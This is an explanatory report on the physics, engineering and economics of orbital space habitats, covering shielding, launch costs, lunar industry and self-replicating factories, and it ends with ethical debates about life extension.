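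Globus and Hall conclude that residents could live in a habitat spinning at four turns a minute, and probably at six. Five published charts of comfortable spin rates give roughly similar limits, between three and six turns a minute at Earth gravity. Spinning may also be easier to tolerate in orbit than on the ground. Eight Skylab astronauts were tested in orbit in a chair spinning at up to 30 turns a minute, and most had no symptoms, although many had been unable to finish the same test on the ground.

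This is reasonable evidence that healthy adults could visit or work in a small habitat, but weaker evidence that a town's population could live in orbit. Most of the studies had ten or fewer subjects, often chosen because they resisted motion sickness, as were all four people in the week-long test. None of the studies lasted more than a few weeks or included a child.

### Why size is limited by the strength of the wall

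A spinning hull has to hold itself together as well as its contents. Take a thin hoop of wall with cross-section S and density ρ. A short arc of it, covering a small angle θ, has a mass of ρSRθ and needs an inward force of ρSRθ × g to keep circling at Earth gravity. If the stress in the wall is σ, the tension at the two ends of the arc supplies an inward force of σSθ. Setting the two equal gives

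σ = ρgR

The thickness cancels out because a thicker wall is stronger and heavier in the same proportion. For steel, with a density of 7,870 kilograms per cubic metre, a radius of 3.2 kilometres gives a stress of 7,870 × 9.81 × 3,200, or 247 megapascals (MPa). Ordinary structural steel starts to stretch permanently at about 250 MPa, so an Island Three cylinder made of it could barely carry its own weight, even with no air, soil or people inside.

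O'Neill therefore relied on steel cables, which can be several times stronger. Only the strength left over after the wall has supported itself can carry the air and contents. If these press outwards with pressure p, and the steel can safely bear a stress of σₘ, the wall must have a thickness of

t = pR/(σₘ − ρgR)

The figures in the table are based on a strong steel with a safe stress of 500 MPa, air at half Earth's pressure, and five tonnes of soil and buildings per square metre.

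| Radius | Stress from the wall's own weight | Thickness needed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 m | 4 MPa | 1.1 cm |
| 224 m | 17 MPa | 4.6 cm |
| 895 m | 69 MPa | 21 cm |
| 3.2 km | 247 MPa | 1.3 m |
| 6 km | 463 MPa | 16 m |
| 6.5 km | 500 MPa | impossible |

Under these assumptions, one Island Three cylinder 32 kilometres long would need about six billion tonnes of steel, more than the world now produces in three years. Such a cylinder is physically possible, and stronger or lighter materials would help a lot, but smaller habitats use material much more efficiently. At a radius of 224 metres, supporting its own weight uses only about 3 per cent of the wall's strength.

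### Shielding against radiation

Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei that arrive from every direction at close to the speed of light. On Earth, about ten tonnes of air above each square metre of ground stops most of them. NASA's group calculated that 4.5 tonnes of lunar rock per square metre of hull would keep the radiation dose below its limit of 5 millisieverts (mSv, a measure of biological damage) a year. Over the surface of the torus, this comes to 9.9 million tonnes, or 98 per cent of the habitat's total mass.

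A thin shield can expose residents to more radiation than no shield at all. When a fast nucleus hits an atom in the shield, it produces a shower of secondary particles, and the shield has to be thick enough to absorb those too. The same problem ruled out magnetic shielding. A magnet light enough to build would have deflected the slower particles, but the faster ones would have hit its structure and exposed residents to about 200 mSv a year.

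The shield in NASA's design does not spin with the habitat, because compressed rock and slag could not bear the stress. The torus spins inside it at 87 metres per second (about 310 kilometres an hour), with a gap of a metre or two between them. The group thought that keeping the two aligned would not be difficult in principle but did not study the problem in detail. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* gives a shield mass of 944,000 tonnes even for MIT's smaller colony.

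Even 4.5 tonnes now looks far too little. Globus and Strout (2016), in *Orbital Space Settlement Radiation Shielding*, repeated the calculation with NASA's modern software. Behind four to five tonnes of lunar soil, residents would receive 149 to 194 mSv a year, at least 30 times the original target. Meeting a looser limit of 20 mSv, and a separate limit for pregnancy, would take 10 to 11 tonnes. The torus would then need about 24 million tonnes of shielding, raising its mass to around 2,400 tonnes per resident. Six to seven tonnes of water or polyethylene would be enough, because the hydrogen in them is good at slowing nuclei without breaking them up.

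Larger habitats need less shielding per person, but the NASA study appears to overstate the saving. It lists only 23 million tonnes of shielding for a cylinder with a radius of 895 metres and 820,000 residents, whereas 4.5 tonnes per square metre over the cylinder's listed surface area comes to about 270 million. With that correction, the habitat's total mass, including structure and air, is around 400 tonnes per resident. Island Three would partly shield itself, because its steel and soil would weigh about 15 tonnes per square metre, but its long strips of window would still need protection.

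### What a low equatorial orbit saves and costs

Earth's magnetic field deflects most cosmic rays near the equator, and the planet blocks those coming from below. Globus and Strout calculate that an unshielded person 500 kilometres above the equator would receive 17.7 mSv a year, compared with 462 mSv in deep space. An ordinary hull would keep exposure within both of their limits.

Globus and colleagues use this result to remove the shield altogether. They say this makes a torus 155 times lighter, but that figure comes from a smaller torus in the NASA study, with a radius of 209 metres. The Stanford torus would be about 52 times lighter. Removing the shield also saves much more mass than spinning faster. Without shielding, the modified Kalpana One would fall from 519 to about 27 tonnes per resident at two turns a minute. Increasing the spin to four turns a minute would reduce this only to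 17 tonnes, although it would make the first habitat much smaller and therefore much easier to build.

The safe region is narrow. At an altitude of 500 kilometres, the unshielded dose rises to 40 mSv a year in an orbit tilted 10 degrees from the equator and 148 mSv at 15 degrees, because the orbit starts to pass through the South Atlantic Anomaly, where trapped radiation comes close to Earth. Directly above the equator, the dose also rises to 40 mSv a year at 600 kilometres. Drag from the thin air would eventually bring down an abandoned habitat, in about 150 years for the small cylinder and sooner once solar panels and radiators are included.

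Residents would also have to accept more radiation than people on Earth. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends the 20 mSv limit for nuclear workers, while the average American receives 3.1 mSv a year from natural sources. Globus and Strout point out that some inhabited places have much higher natural levels with no known major harm. But they also cite an American recommendation that space workers' lifetime dose should stay below 10 mSv for each year of their age. With up to two tonnes of plastic shielding per square metre, the dose at 500 kilometres never falls below about 12 mSv a year, so people who lived there from birth would exceed the space workers' limit at every age.

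### Air, food and waste heat

NASA's colony would grow nearly all its own food, since importing it would mean launching 1.67 tonnes per person each year. The study allotted 44 square metres of crops to each resident, stacked on three levels. Plants would also turn carbon dioxide back into oxygen, and a high-pressure treatment facility would break waste down into sterile water, gas and ash. The air would have Earth's normal amount of oxygen but only about a third of its nitrogen, because the Moon could not supply nitrogen.

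Trials on Earth have come close to closing these cycles, but only for a few people at a time. In BIOS-3, a sealed 315-cubic-metre chamber in Siberia, crews of up to three lived for as long as six months in the early 1970s. Plants renewed nearly all the air, but much of the food came from outside. At Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing, two teams of four student volunteers took turns living inside for a total of 370 days in 2017 and 2018, and the organisers reported recycling about 98 per cent of materials.

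Eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a much larger complex of glasshouses in Arizona, from 1991 to 1993. They grew about four-fifths of their food on roughly 250 square metres of farmland per person, nearly six times the crop area allowed in NASA's study. Over 16 months, microbes in the rich soil used up so much oxygen that it fell from 21 per cent of the air to about 14, and the managers had to pump more in. The microbes also released carbon dioxide, but the concrete walls absorbed much of it, which made the problem harder to detect.

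People in a large habitat have more time to correct such faults. A person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. If the plants and air filters all stopped, the gas would take about seven weeks to reach the NASA study's safety limit in the Stanford torus, but only about eight days in the small low-orbit cylinder, which has a sixth as much air space per person. Anthony Longman, an architect who worked on a NASA-funded habitat design, told Cooper and Popeski that growing plants without soil has too many points of failure for permanent, large-scale use. He would use it to feed a small crew for the first few years, while they used fungi to turn lunar rock into soil.

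Nearly all the light and electricity used inside a habitat ends up as heat, which can leave only as infrared radiation. A surface at absolute temperature T emits εσT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. At 20 °C, a good radiator emits about 375 watts per square metre. If lighting crops and running homes took 10 kilowatts per resident, each resident would need about 27 square metres of radiator, or 270,000 square metres for the whole torus. A radiator that size is a large structure but needs no new physics. It must sit outside the shield, which would otherwise trap the heat.

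### Debris

A one-centimetre piece of aluminium hitting a habitat at ten kilometres per second carries about as much energy as a family car travelling at 35 kilometres an hour. The European Space Agency estimates that more than a million pieces of debris at least this big orbit Earth. An equatorial habitat would have difficulty avoiding them, because everything orbiting at the same height crosses the equator twice per orbit.

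A bigger habitat is more likely to be hit but loses its air more slowly. The International Space Station would lose most of its air within about twenty minutes through a hole ten centimetres across. The small low-orbit cylinder holds 700 tonnes of air and would lose only about a fifth of it in a day through the same hole, so residents would have time to find and patch it. A collision with a whole satellite would be much more dangerous.

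### Pregnancy and childhood

In *A City on Mars* (2023), a sceptical survey of plans for living in space, Kelly and Zach Weinersmith make reproduction one of their main objections to early settlement. Almost everything doctors know about the body in space comes from healthy, carefully selected adults who stayed between a few days and a little over a year. Nobody knows whether a pregnancy there would go normally or whether a child's bones, muscles and sense of balance would develop properly. The Weinersmiths want researchers to find out before anyone settles, because otherwise the first children would be test subjects.

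Advocates of orbital habitats accept much of this and use it to argue against settling the Moon and Mars, where gravity is about one-sixth and three-eighths of Earth's. Globus and colleagues expect children raised there to have very weak bones and muscles. *Space Settlement Should Use 1 g Shielded Space Platforms* also argues that it is easier to provide enough gravity and shielding in open space than on the Moon or Mars. Globus and Hall add that doctors don't need to understand every effect of low gravity if a habitat provides normal gravity, just as nobody worries about gravity when flying from Seattle to Sydney.

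Spinning the habitat is a good solution for bones and muscles, but it does not reproduce Earth's gravity exactly. A child in the small cylinder would learn to walk, throw and balance where weight changes by 13 per cent depending on the direction of movement. Children might adapt more easily than adults, or they might have trouble if they later moved to Earth, but no experiment has tested either possibility.

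Spin also doesn't protect against radiation. Globus and Strout set their pregnancy limit at 5 milligrays (a unit of absorbed radiation energy) because that was the highest dose at which studies had found no increase in childhood cancer. The ICRP recommends a limit about a fifth as high for pregnant women exposed at work, not counting natural background. At 500 kilometres, a thin hull would let through roughly 3 milligrays in nine months. The studies behind these limits mostly involved radiation from X-ray machines and atomic bombs, which delivers a large dose quickly and contains no heavy nuclei. Globus and Strout acknowledge that there is essentially no data on how low doses of cosmic rays affect human pregnancy.

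Researchers could answer many of these questions by raising several generations of mice in a centrifuge in equatorial orbit. The mice would experience the same radiation and gravity as settlers, and the experiment would take a few years rather than decades. Healthy mice would not prove that human children would be safe, but discovering harm in mice before people settled there could save a great deal of money and suffering.

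### How far today's stations are from a habitat

The International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes and usually has a crew of seven. It recycles nearly all its water but gets its food from Earth. It does not spin, and nobody lives there permanently. Its orbit is tilted 52 degrees from the equator, so it regularly passes through the South Atlantic Anomaly. The small cylinder would have 20 times the station's mass and hold 70 times as many people.

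The station also uses about 60 tonnes per person, more than three times the 17 tonnes that Globus and colleagues allow, without providing gravity or farms. Some of that mass is for laboratories that a town would not need, and more people can share equipment in a large structure. Even so, no existing station comes close to 17 tonnes per resident.

Globus and colleagues propose building a series of progressively larger space stations and hotels, each with better recycling than the last. Longman and the engineer Robert Skelton designed a habitat that starts as a small inflatable cylinder and grows from the inside until it houses 8,000 people. Either approach would let engineers test rotation, farming and repairs on a small scale first.

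Nobody has produced a complete engineering design for any of these habitats. In March 2026, the National Space Society approved a five-year project to produce the first, for a habitat with a nominal population of 1,000. In the project's terms of reference, the society acknowledges that many people do not think the feasibility of orbital settlements has been fully established (NSS, 2026). The project's draft list of open questions includes the habitat's shape, the size of its radiators, how to shield it, how to grow its food and how many people it needs.

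## Where the material, labour and money for habitats would come from

SpaceX may soon be able to launch a small habitat from Earth at a price rich residents could afford. Large, shielded habitats need so much material that most of it would have to come from the Moon or asteroids, where nobody has yet built a mine or a factory. Robots could do the mining and manufacturing, but that would weaken the original reason for building habitats, which was to house the workers of a space industry.

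### Launching everything from Earth

Jones, Arredondo and colleagues reviewed the economics of very large rockets in June 2026 for The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US government. They put the cost of launching on SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 at about $4,000 a kilogram. Starship, the company's much larger rocket, could be far cheaper per kilogram if SpaceX can reuse both stages and fill it with 150 tonnes of cargo.

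In three hypothetical scenarios, Starship's launch cost falls to $233, $133 and $67 a kilogram after about ten flights. These figures cover only running costs, because by then SpaceX has written off the cost of building the rocket. Spreading that cost evenly over ten flights gives averages of about $300, $200 and $100 a kilogram. The $100 average requires a rocket that costs $50 million to build and $10 million to fly again. *A Trillion Tons in Orbit* (Balkus, 2025) cites an even more optimistic figure of $25 a kilogram.

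The table multiplies these costs by the mass per resident of three designs.

| Design | Tonnes per resident | At $4,000/kg | At $300/kg | At $100/kg | At $25/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small low-orbit cylinder | 17 | $68 million | $5.1 million | $1.7 million | $425,000 |
| Stanford torus | 1,010 | $4 billion | $303 million | $101 million | $25 million |
| Stanford torus, thicker shield | 2,400 | $9.6 billion | $720 million | $240 million | $60 million |

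Even at the prices in the last column, a place in the torus would be very expensive, and those prices cover only the trip to low Earth orbit. In NASA's design, the torus is about as far away as the Moon.

The small cylinder, by contrast, would fill 57 Starships. Launching it at $100 a kilogram would cost $850 million, less than 5% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, which was $18.67 billion according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

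At $100 a kilogram, launch would no longer be the main expense. An airliner costs very roughly $1,000 per kilogram to buy. If the cylinder cost the same per kilogram, each resident's 17 tonnes would come to $17 million, ten times the launch bill. Without farms on board, launching food would add $167,000 a year for each resident.

### How far Starship has come

Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth flight (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). One engine on each stage shut down early. On the next flight, the upper stage spent 22.5 hours in space before mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it on 14 November. SpaceX called off the catch of the lower stage because of a fuel-system alarm (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*).

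Catching an upper stage is a big step towards cheap launch, but the savings come from reusing it. Starship's sixteenth flight will use two new vehicles (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*). SpaceX is aiming to launch on 16 December at the earliest, 33 days after the previous flight, which would be the shortest gap so far (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*).

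Starship is also still flying with light loads. It released 26 satellites in November, and Jones and colleagues say the new model weighs up to two tonnes, so the cargo was probably no more than about 52 tonnes. A launch that would cost $100 per kilogram when full costs $300 per kilogram when it carries a third of its capacity.

SpaceX's finance chief, Brett Johnsen, expects Starship to cut the cost per kilogram tenfold and says the company is building capacity for thousands of launches a year (张, in *IPO前夜，SpaceX CFO详解“五位一体超级闭环*). At 3,000 full flights a year, launching the Stanford torus would take 22 years. SpaceX has put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit since 2023 (Fortune, 2026), which is less than the mass of the small cylinder.

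The space shuttle is a discouraging precedent. Law recounts that NASA promised 50 flights a year at about $10 million each, but the shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, and the full cost of a flight reached roughly $1.5 billion. Starship has better prospects, since SpaceX already reuses Falcon 9 boosters routinely and one has flown 35 times. But those boosters never reach orbital speed, so they face much less heat on the way down than Starship's upper stage.

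### Throwing rock off the Moon

O'Neill planned to avoid most of these launches by building with lunar rock. Lifting a kilogram completely out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, compared with 2.8 megajoules for the Moon's, or about eight cents' worth of electricity.

The Moon also has no air, so cargo can leave the ground at full speed without burning up. O'Neill proposed launching it with a mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult. Coils along a track switch on one after another and pull a bucket of rock forward. At the end the bucket brakes, the rock flies on, and the bucket returns for another load. The track needs a length of

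L = v²/(2a)

where v is the launch speed and a is the acceleration. The Moon's escape velocity is 2.4 kilometres per second. At 100 times Earth's gravity, which would kill a passenger but does no harm to rock, the track would be just under three kilometres long.

Launching ten million tonnes of rock, roughly the mass of the Stanford torus, would take ten years at 32 kilograms a second. Accelerating the rock would take about 90 megawatts before losses, so the launcher would need a modest power station. Catching the rock may be harder. A load that left the track one centimetre per second too fast would be well over a kilometre off course after two days.

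In *The cost of O'Neil habitation*, Liu (2025) estimates that each resident of a spacious O'Neill cylinder would need 2,400 tonnes of material, mostly farm soil. Launching this material from the Moon, at 10 megajoules a kilogram, would use about $720,000 worth of electricity. Part of the energy estimate came from a chatbot. Even if the estimate is several times too low, electricity is a minor cost compared with the mines, power stations and catapult, which Liu leaves out.

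Cheaper rockets make that equipment harder to justify. If launches from Earth cost $4,000 a kilogram, a lunar mining and launch system that cost $100 billion and then delivered material almost free would pay for itself after 25,000 tonnes. At $100 a kilogram, that would take a million tonnes. The shielded torus would still need far more material than that, but the small cylinder would need far less.

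Lunar soil contains plenty of oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium, and any of the soil will do for shielding. It has very little carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen, which people and crops need. Some asteroids are rich in carbon and water, but reaching them takes months or years, and their weak gravity makes digging awkward.

### Why power from space did not pay

O'Neill needed a product that Earth would buy, and after the 1973 oil crisis he chose electricity. Workers in the first colony would build solar power satellites from lunar material. The satellites would turn sunlight into microwaves and beam them to receivers on the ground. A panel in orbit gets around five times as much sunlight as one on Earth because it is rarely in shadow and is above the clouds and nearly all of the air.

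The plan required a huge investment before the first sale, because a mine, a mass driver, a smelter and a town all had to be working before anyone could build a power station. According to Balkus, O'Neill later estimated that a cylinder for one million people would cost $3 trillion. That was $1.1 trillion more than the US economy produced in 1976. The plan also depended on cheap launches, which the shuttle never provided.

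Meanwhile, the alternatives to solar power from orbit became cheaper. Oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, and solar panels on Earth now cost less than a hundredth of what they did in the mid-1970s. If a panel in orbit receives five times as much sunlight as one on the ground, but half the power is lost on the way to the customer, it delivers only two and a half times as much power. With ground panels so cheap, that is too little to cover the cost of launches and expensive orbital panels, although the power supplied at night is worth more.

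The satellites also don't need the colony. Even Senator Proxmire, who attacked the colonies, apparently did not oppose the satellites, according to Law.

Companies are now trying to sell solar power from orbit without building a town there. Jones and colleagues report that the start-up Overview Energy has agreed to supply up to a gigawatt for Meta's data centres, with commercial service possible from 2030. They also cite a 2025 analysis led by the California Institute of Technology, in which 11 Starship launches carry as many solar modules as 280 Falcon 9 launches. If such projects succeed, they will help pay for rockets, but their builders will have little reason to move workers into orbit.

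### Factories that copy themselves

Automation lowers the cost of building habitats by removing the need to launch most of the equipment. In 1980, the NASA summer study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. Robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would turn these into parts for a second factory. The designers thought the seed factory could copy itself in about a year.

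Growing from 100 tonnes of machinery to 10 million is a 100,000-fold increase, which takes 17 doublings (2^17 is about 131,000). But a habitat builder might need far less machinery, because nearly all of the Stanford torus's mass is shielding made of mostly unprocessed rock. A factory that can copy itself in a year can also make its own mass in other products in that time, so 200,000 tonnes of machinery could produce the rest of the torus in about a year.

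| Size of industry | Doublings from 100 tonnes | If each takes 1 year | If each takes 2 years | If each takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tonnes | 11 | 11 years | 22 years | 55 years |
| 10 million tonnes | 17 | 17 years | 34 years | 85 years |

The doubling time matters much more than the size of the seed, because landing 1,000 tonnes instead of 100 would save only three or four doublings.

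Lunar conditions could easily lengthen the time a factory takes to copy itself. Nights on most of the Moon last two weeks, so a solar-powered factory without storage would stand idle half the time and take twice as long. Lunar dust is sharp and wears out moving parts. If a factory takes five years to copy itself and its machines last only five years, each copy only replaces the factory that made it, and capacity doesn't grow.

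*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), by Philip Metzger and three colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, proposes starting with much less. People on Earth would remotely operate simple machines landed on the Moon, which would make cruder machines from lunar material. Each generation could make more of its own parts than the last. In their model, landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years would produce 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes and manufacturing faster would produce 40,000 tonnes of equipment and up to 100,000 robots.

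The second result is roughly thousandfold growth in 20 years, or a doubling every two years. Metzger and colleagues describe their modelling as simple and in need of further analysis. They modelled which growth rates would be enough, but had no working lunar factory in which to measure one. The nearest test so far was on Mars, where a NASA instrument made 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere between 2021 and 2023.

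### The parts that are hardest to make

In NASA's 1980 study, a lunar factory would make 90 to 96 per cent of its own parts by mass. The rest would come from Earth, mainly light items that are hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

A fast-growing industry would need a lot of cargo from Earth even if it imported only a small share of its mass. If 4 per cent of every new tonne came from Earth, growing to 200,000 tonnes would require 8,000 tonnes of imports, and growing to 10 million would require 400,000. At 10 per cent, growing to 10 million would require a million tonnes. Carrying this cargo to the Moon would cost much more than carrying it to low orbit, because a Starship bound for the lunar surface has to refuel several times on the way.

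Chips are the hardest part to replace. The machines that print the most advanced ones weigh 150 tonnes or more, so just one would outweigh NASA's whole seed factory. Each has over 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. A chip plant also needs very pure chemicals and water. Metzger and colleagues therefore leave chip-making to the fifth of their six generations.

Chips weigh so little that, for a long time, it would make more sense to ship them from Earth than to build a lunar chip plant. If each one-tonne robot needed a kilogram of chips, 100,000 robots would need only 100 tonnes. Motors, wiring and plastics are a bigger problem because they weigh far more and the Moon has little copper or carbon to make them from.

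### How fast robots could build robots

On Earth, every supplier is already in place. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, predicts three stages of industrial growth. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the whole system could copy itself about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

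Binder's calculation from US production tables also gives a doubling time of about a year. This agreement gives some support to the one-year column in the table above, but only for an industry on Earth. Both estimates assume that AI can do every job.

If industry on Earth did grow this fast, habitats might not need lunar factories. The world already makes ten million tonnes of steel in about two days. A much larger automated economy could build tens of thousands of rockets, and factors such as fuel, noise and pollution of the upper atmosphere would then limit the number of launches. Lunar industry would become attractive once people wanted more launches than those limits allowed.

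*Eternity in six hours* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes an extreme case of self-replication, in which robots take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. Each batch of collectors powers the mining of material for a larger one. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know whether a civilisation could collect enough energy to send probes to other galaxies. They calculated that if the robots started with one square kilometre of collectors, and material was used five years after it was mined, the job would take 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four.

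This calculation covers energy and matter, and it assumes that the machines already exist and work reliably. But it does show that raw material would not limit the number of habitats, since half of Mercury's mass would be enough for more than 100 million billion people at 1,000 tonnes each.

### Data centres and factories without residents

The space projects that companies announced in 2026 are mostly for computing. SpaceX has proposed up to a million data-centre satellites in low orbit, and Fortune reports that it plans to begin deploying them as early as 2028. Google is studying a similar project. In orbit, solar panels produce power almost continuously, and operators don't have to buy land or wait for a grid connection.

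Johnsen's long-term goal is to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year. At 100 kilowatts per tonne of satellite, that would require launching a million tonnes a year. Rockets with that capacity could launch the small cylinder in about three days, or the Stanford torus in ten years. Customers for computing would have paid to develop these rockets, which is probably the best economic argument for habitats at present.

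Funding habitats from orbital data centres depends on a business that doesn't yet exist. Jones and colleagues list radiation damage, expensive repairs and above all the difficulty of getting rid of heat as obstacles, and say it is unclear whether orbital data centres can compete with those on the ground. SpaceX warns in the filing for its stock market listing that its plans for orbital computing and lunar industry "may not achieve commercial viability", Reuters reports. Companies have to list such risks by law, so the warning is weak evidence of private doubts. SpaceX's spending is more informative. In the first quarter of 2026, it put $7.7 billion into AI infrastructure and $1 billion into its space business, according to SpaceWar, and orbital data centres did not yet appear among its assets.

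Even if the satellites were a great success, they might not lead to anyone living in orbit. They need no crew, and SpaceX already replaces its internet satellites when they wear out instead of sending people to repair them. A million more satellites could also crowd the low orbits where small habitats would be safe without heavy shielding.

Plans for the Moon have the same weakness. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has talked about "a self-growing city on the Moon", according to Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*. He has also suggested building AI satellites in lunar factories and launching them with a mass driver. O'Neill wanted to use a mass driver too, but his factories needed thousands of people, whereas Musk's would use robots to keep that number as low as possible.

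Lunar industry could still help settlement by making structural metal and shielding cheap. SpaceX gives Musk incentives to pursue both settlement and industry in space. One of his pay awards requires a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars, and another requires data centres in space that use 100 terawatts, about five times the power that humanity uses now (NASA爱好者 (2026), in *SpaceX的终极赌注*). The data centres would pay for themselves if customers wanted the computing, but the colony has no comparable source of income.

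### Who would pay to live in orbit

*Market Analysis of a Privately Owned and Operated Space Station* (Crane, Corbin and colleagues, 2017) is the best study of what such a station could earn, though it predates Starship. It identified 21 possible sources of income, including tourism, research and advertising, and estimated revenue at $455 million to $1.19 billion a year and costs at $463 million to $2.25 billion. The station would make a profit only if revenue was high and costs were low, and venture capitalists told the researchers that the estimates were too uncertain for them to invest.

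Starship could lower those costs greatly. But in the low estimate, more than half of the revenue came from making special optical fibres, and in the high one, much of it came from assembling satellites. Robots may well do both kinds of work. Demand for visits has been weak too. Jones and colleagues report that NASA has scaled back its support for private stations because the expected tourism and commercial research had not appeared. The companies reply that they have already raised a lot of private capital.

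If people have no work to do in orbit, they would have to want to live there for its own sake. This is less far-fetched in the kind of economy Binder describes. At $100 a kilogram for launch and airliner prices for construction, a place in the small cylinder would cost about $19 million. If average incomes rose a hundredfold, that would be as affordable as $190,000 is today. Even if only one person in 10,000 wanted a place, that would be about 800,000 people, enough to fill more than 1,600 small cylinders.

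Some people might go to a habitat for the views or for low-gravity sports near its axis. Others might want to found a community with its own rules, an attraction Balkus emphasises. Jeff Bezos, who attended Princeton while O'Neill taught there, founded the rocket company Blue Origin, aiming to eventually move heavy industry and millions of people into space. Someone as rich as Bezos could build a first habitat without expecting a profit, as governments did with the International Space Station.

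### Mars and empty land on Earth

Musk has compared building an O'Neill cylinder to building the "United States in the middle of the ocean". He objects that a habitat has to import everything, whereas Mars already has ground, water ice and carbon dioxide. Mars's advantage is largest for radiation shielding, because settlers could pile local soil over their homes, while builders in orbit would have to transport every tonne of shielding.

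An orbital habitat, unlike Mars, can provide full gravity. In low orbit it is also hours away from Earth, while Balkus notes that help would take about six months to reach Mars. A habitat could trade more easily too, because Mars has just enough air to make mass drivers impractical, so a colony there would have to export by rocket. Low orbit looks like the better choice for a small settlement that depends on Earth for food, spare parts and visitors, but Mars becomes more attractive for a large settlement intended to supply itself.

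Empty land on Earth is a much better place to live than space. The Sahara is nearly as big as the United States and has only a few million inhabitants, and it has air, gravity and radiation shielding. Antarctica has all three too, yet only about a thousand people spend the winter there, almost all at research stations that governments pay for. Cheap robots would make it easier to build orbital habitats, but they would also make it easier to irrigate deserts or build floating cities, neither of which requires launching anything into space.

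O'Neill's worry about overpopulation has also faded. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly. If people started living much longer, the population could keep growing, but they would probably settle much of the cheaper land on Earth before they needed to move into orbit for more room.

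## Whether these outcomes would be good

Longer lives are the easiest of the three outcomes to defend, because the main reasons for wanting them are also the main reasons for wanting medicine. Space settlement and a rapid AI takeoff could save or create far more lives, but either could also help cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. Whether they would be good depends on how large that risk is and how much people who don't exist yet should count.

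### The case for longer lives

The philosopher Ingemar Patrick Linden argues in *The Case Against Death* that death is bad because it takes away everything a person would have gone on to enjoy, including skills and relationships built over decades. He wants medicine to offer "contingent immortality". As Moeller, Shorrocks and Lemna (2025) explain in *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, people would then live until an accident or a murderer killed them or they chose to die.

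Gems (2011), in *Tragedy and delight*, defends research on ageing without assuming that a longer life is better. Slower ageing would postpone cancer, dementia and heart disease together, and he compares the reduction in suffering this could bring to that achieved by antibiotics. In laboratory animals, treatments that delay these diseases also lengthen life, so people who dislike the prospect of very long lives may have to accept them as a side effect. He admits that this reasoning has no stopping point, because patients would still get the same diseases later and doctors would then have the same reason to postpone them again.

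Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging*, estimated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. The first figure is more than $100,000 per American. They inferred these values from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, so most of this value would not appear as extra economic output. They also found that better health in old age was worth more than extra years in today's state of health. Sinclair has a commercial interest in treatments that slow ageing, but the method is standard, and governments also use it to decide how much to spend on road safety.

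### Boredom, meaning and imagination

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a play about a woman who stops ageing at 42 and is bored and indifferent three hundred years later. Everything that could interest a person of her character has already happened to her, and she lets herself die. Williams thought endless life would not be good for anyone. People whose characters stayed the same would run out of things worth doing. People whose characters changed enough to keep them interested might become so different that their earlier selves would have no reason to look forward to that life.

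John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that many pleasures, such as music and good food, stay enjoyable if people leave enough time between them. Williams's argument is about living forever, whereas Linden's contingent immortality would leave people free to stop living. Boredom is a good reason to preserve that choice, though it hardly justifies denying anyone a first extra century of life.

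The bioethicist Leon Kass makes a different objection, that mortality gives life its meaning. On this view, people use their time well because it is limited, just as they appreciate a flower more because they know it will wither. Ringel, Ringel and Caplan (2025) reply in *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* that a tulip in bloom is beautiful in itself, and most people would be delighted if it lasted another month. They add that research on ageing offers more time, not immortality, so life would still be finite.

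Moeller and colleagues give the most careful version of Kass's idea. They argue that a teacher who knows she has few years gives her students something more meaningful by spending those years on them. People also choose limits for the sake of meaning, as when they marry only one person. Moeller and colleagues conclude that someone could reasonably refuse treatment and live about a century. This doesn't justify withholding treatment from people who feel differently, and Moeller and colleagues don't claim that it does.

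Levin (2024), in *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better*, rejects the confidence of both sides. Following Kant, she argues that people can understand their own existence only as limited in time, so they cannot compare it with an ageless one. She concludes that governments have no rational basis for spending public money on pursuing agelessness. For individuals, she relies on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which changes people so much that they cannot know beforehand what it will be like for them.

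Levin's argument works well against promises of endless happiness but less well against the choices people would face, because escape velocity would arrive one treatment at a time. A 70-year-old offered ten more healthy years doesn't have to imagine eternity, and already knows what a healthy year is like. Paul's best-known example is having a child, which people do every day without knowing how it will change them.

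### Population, power and access

Overpopulation depends more on births than on deaths. If women have 1.6 children on average, each generation is about 0.8 times the size of the last. Even if nobody ever died, a generation and all its descendants would never exceed 5 times the original number (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5). With two children per woman, the population would grow without limit, by one generation every thirty years or so.

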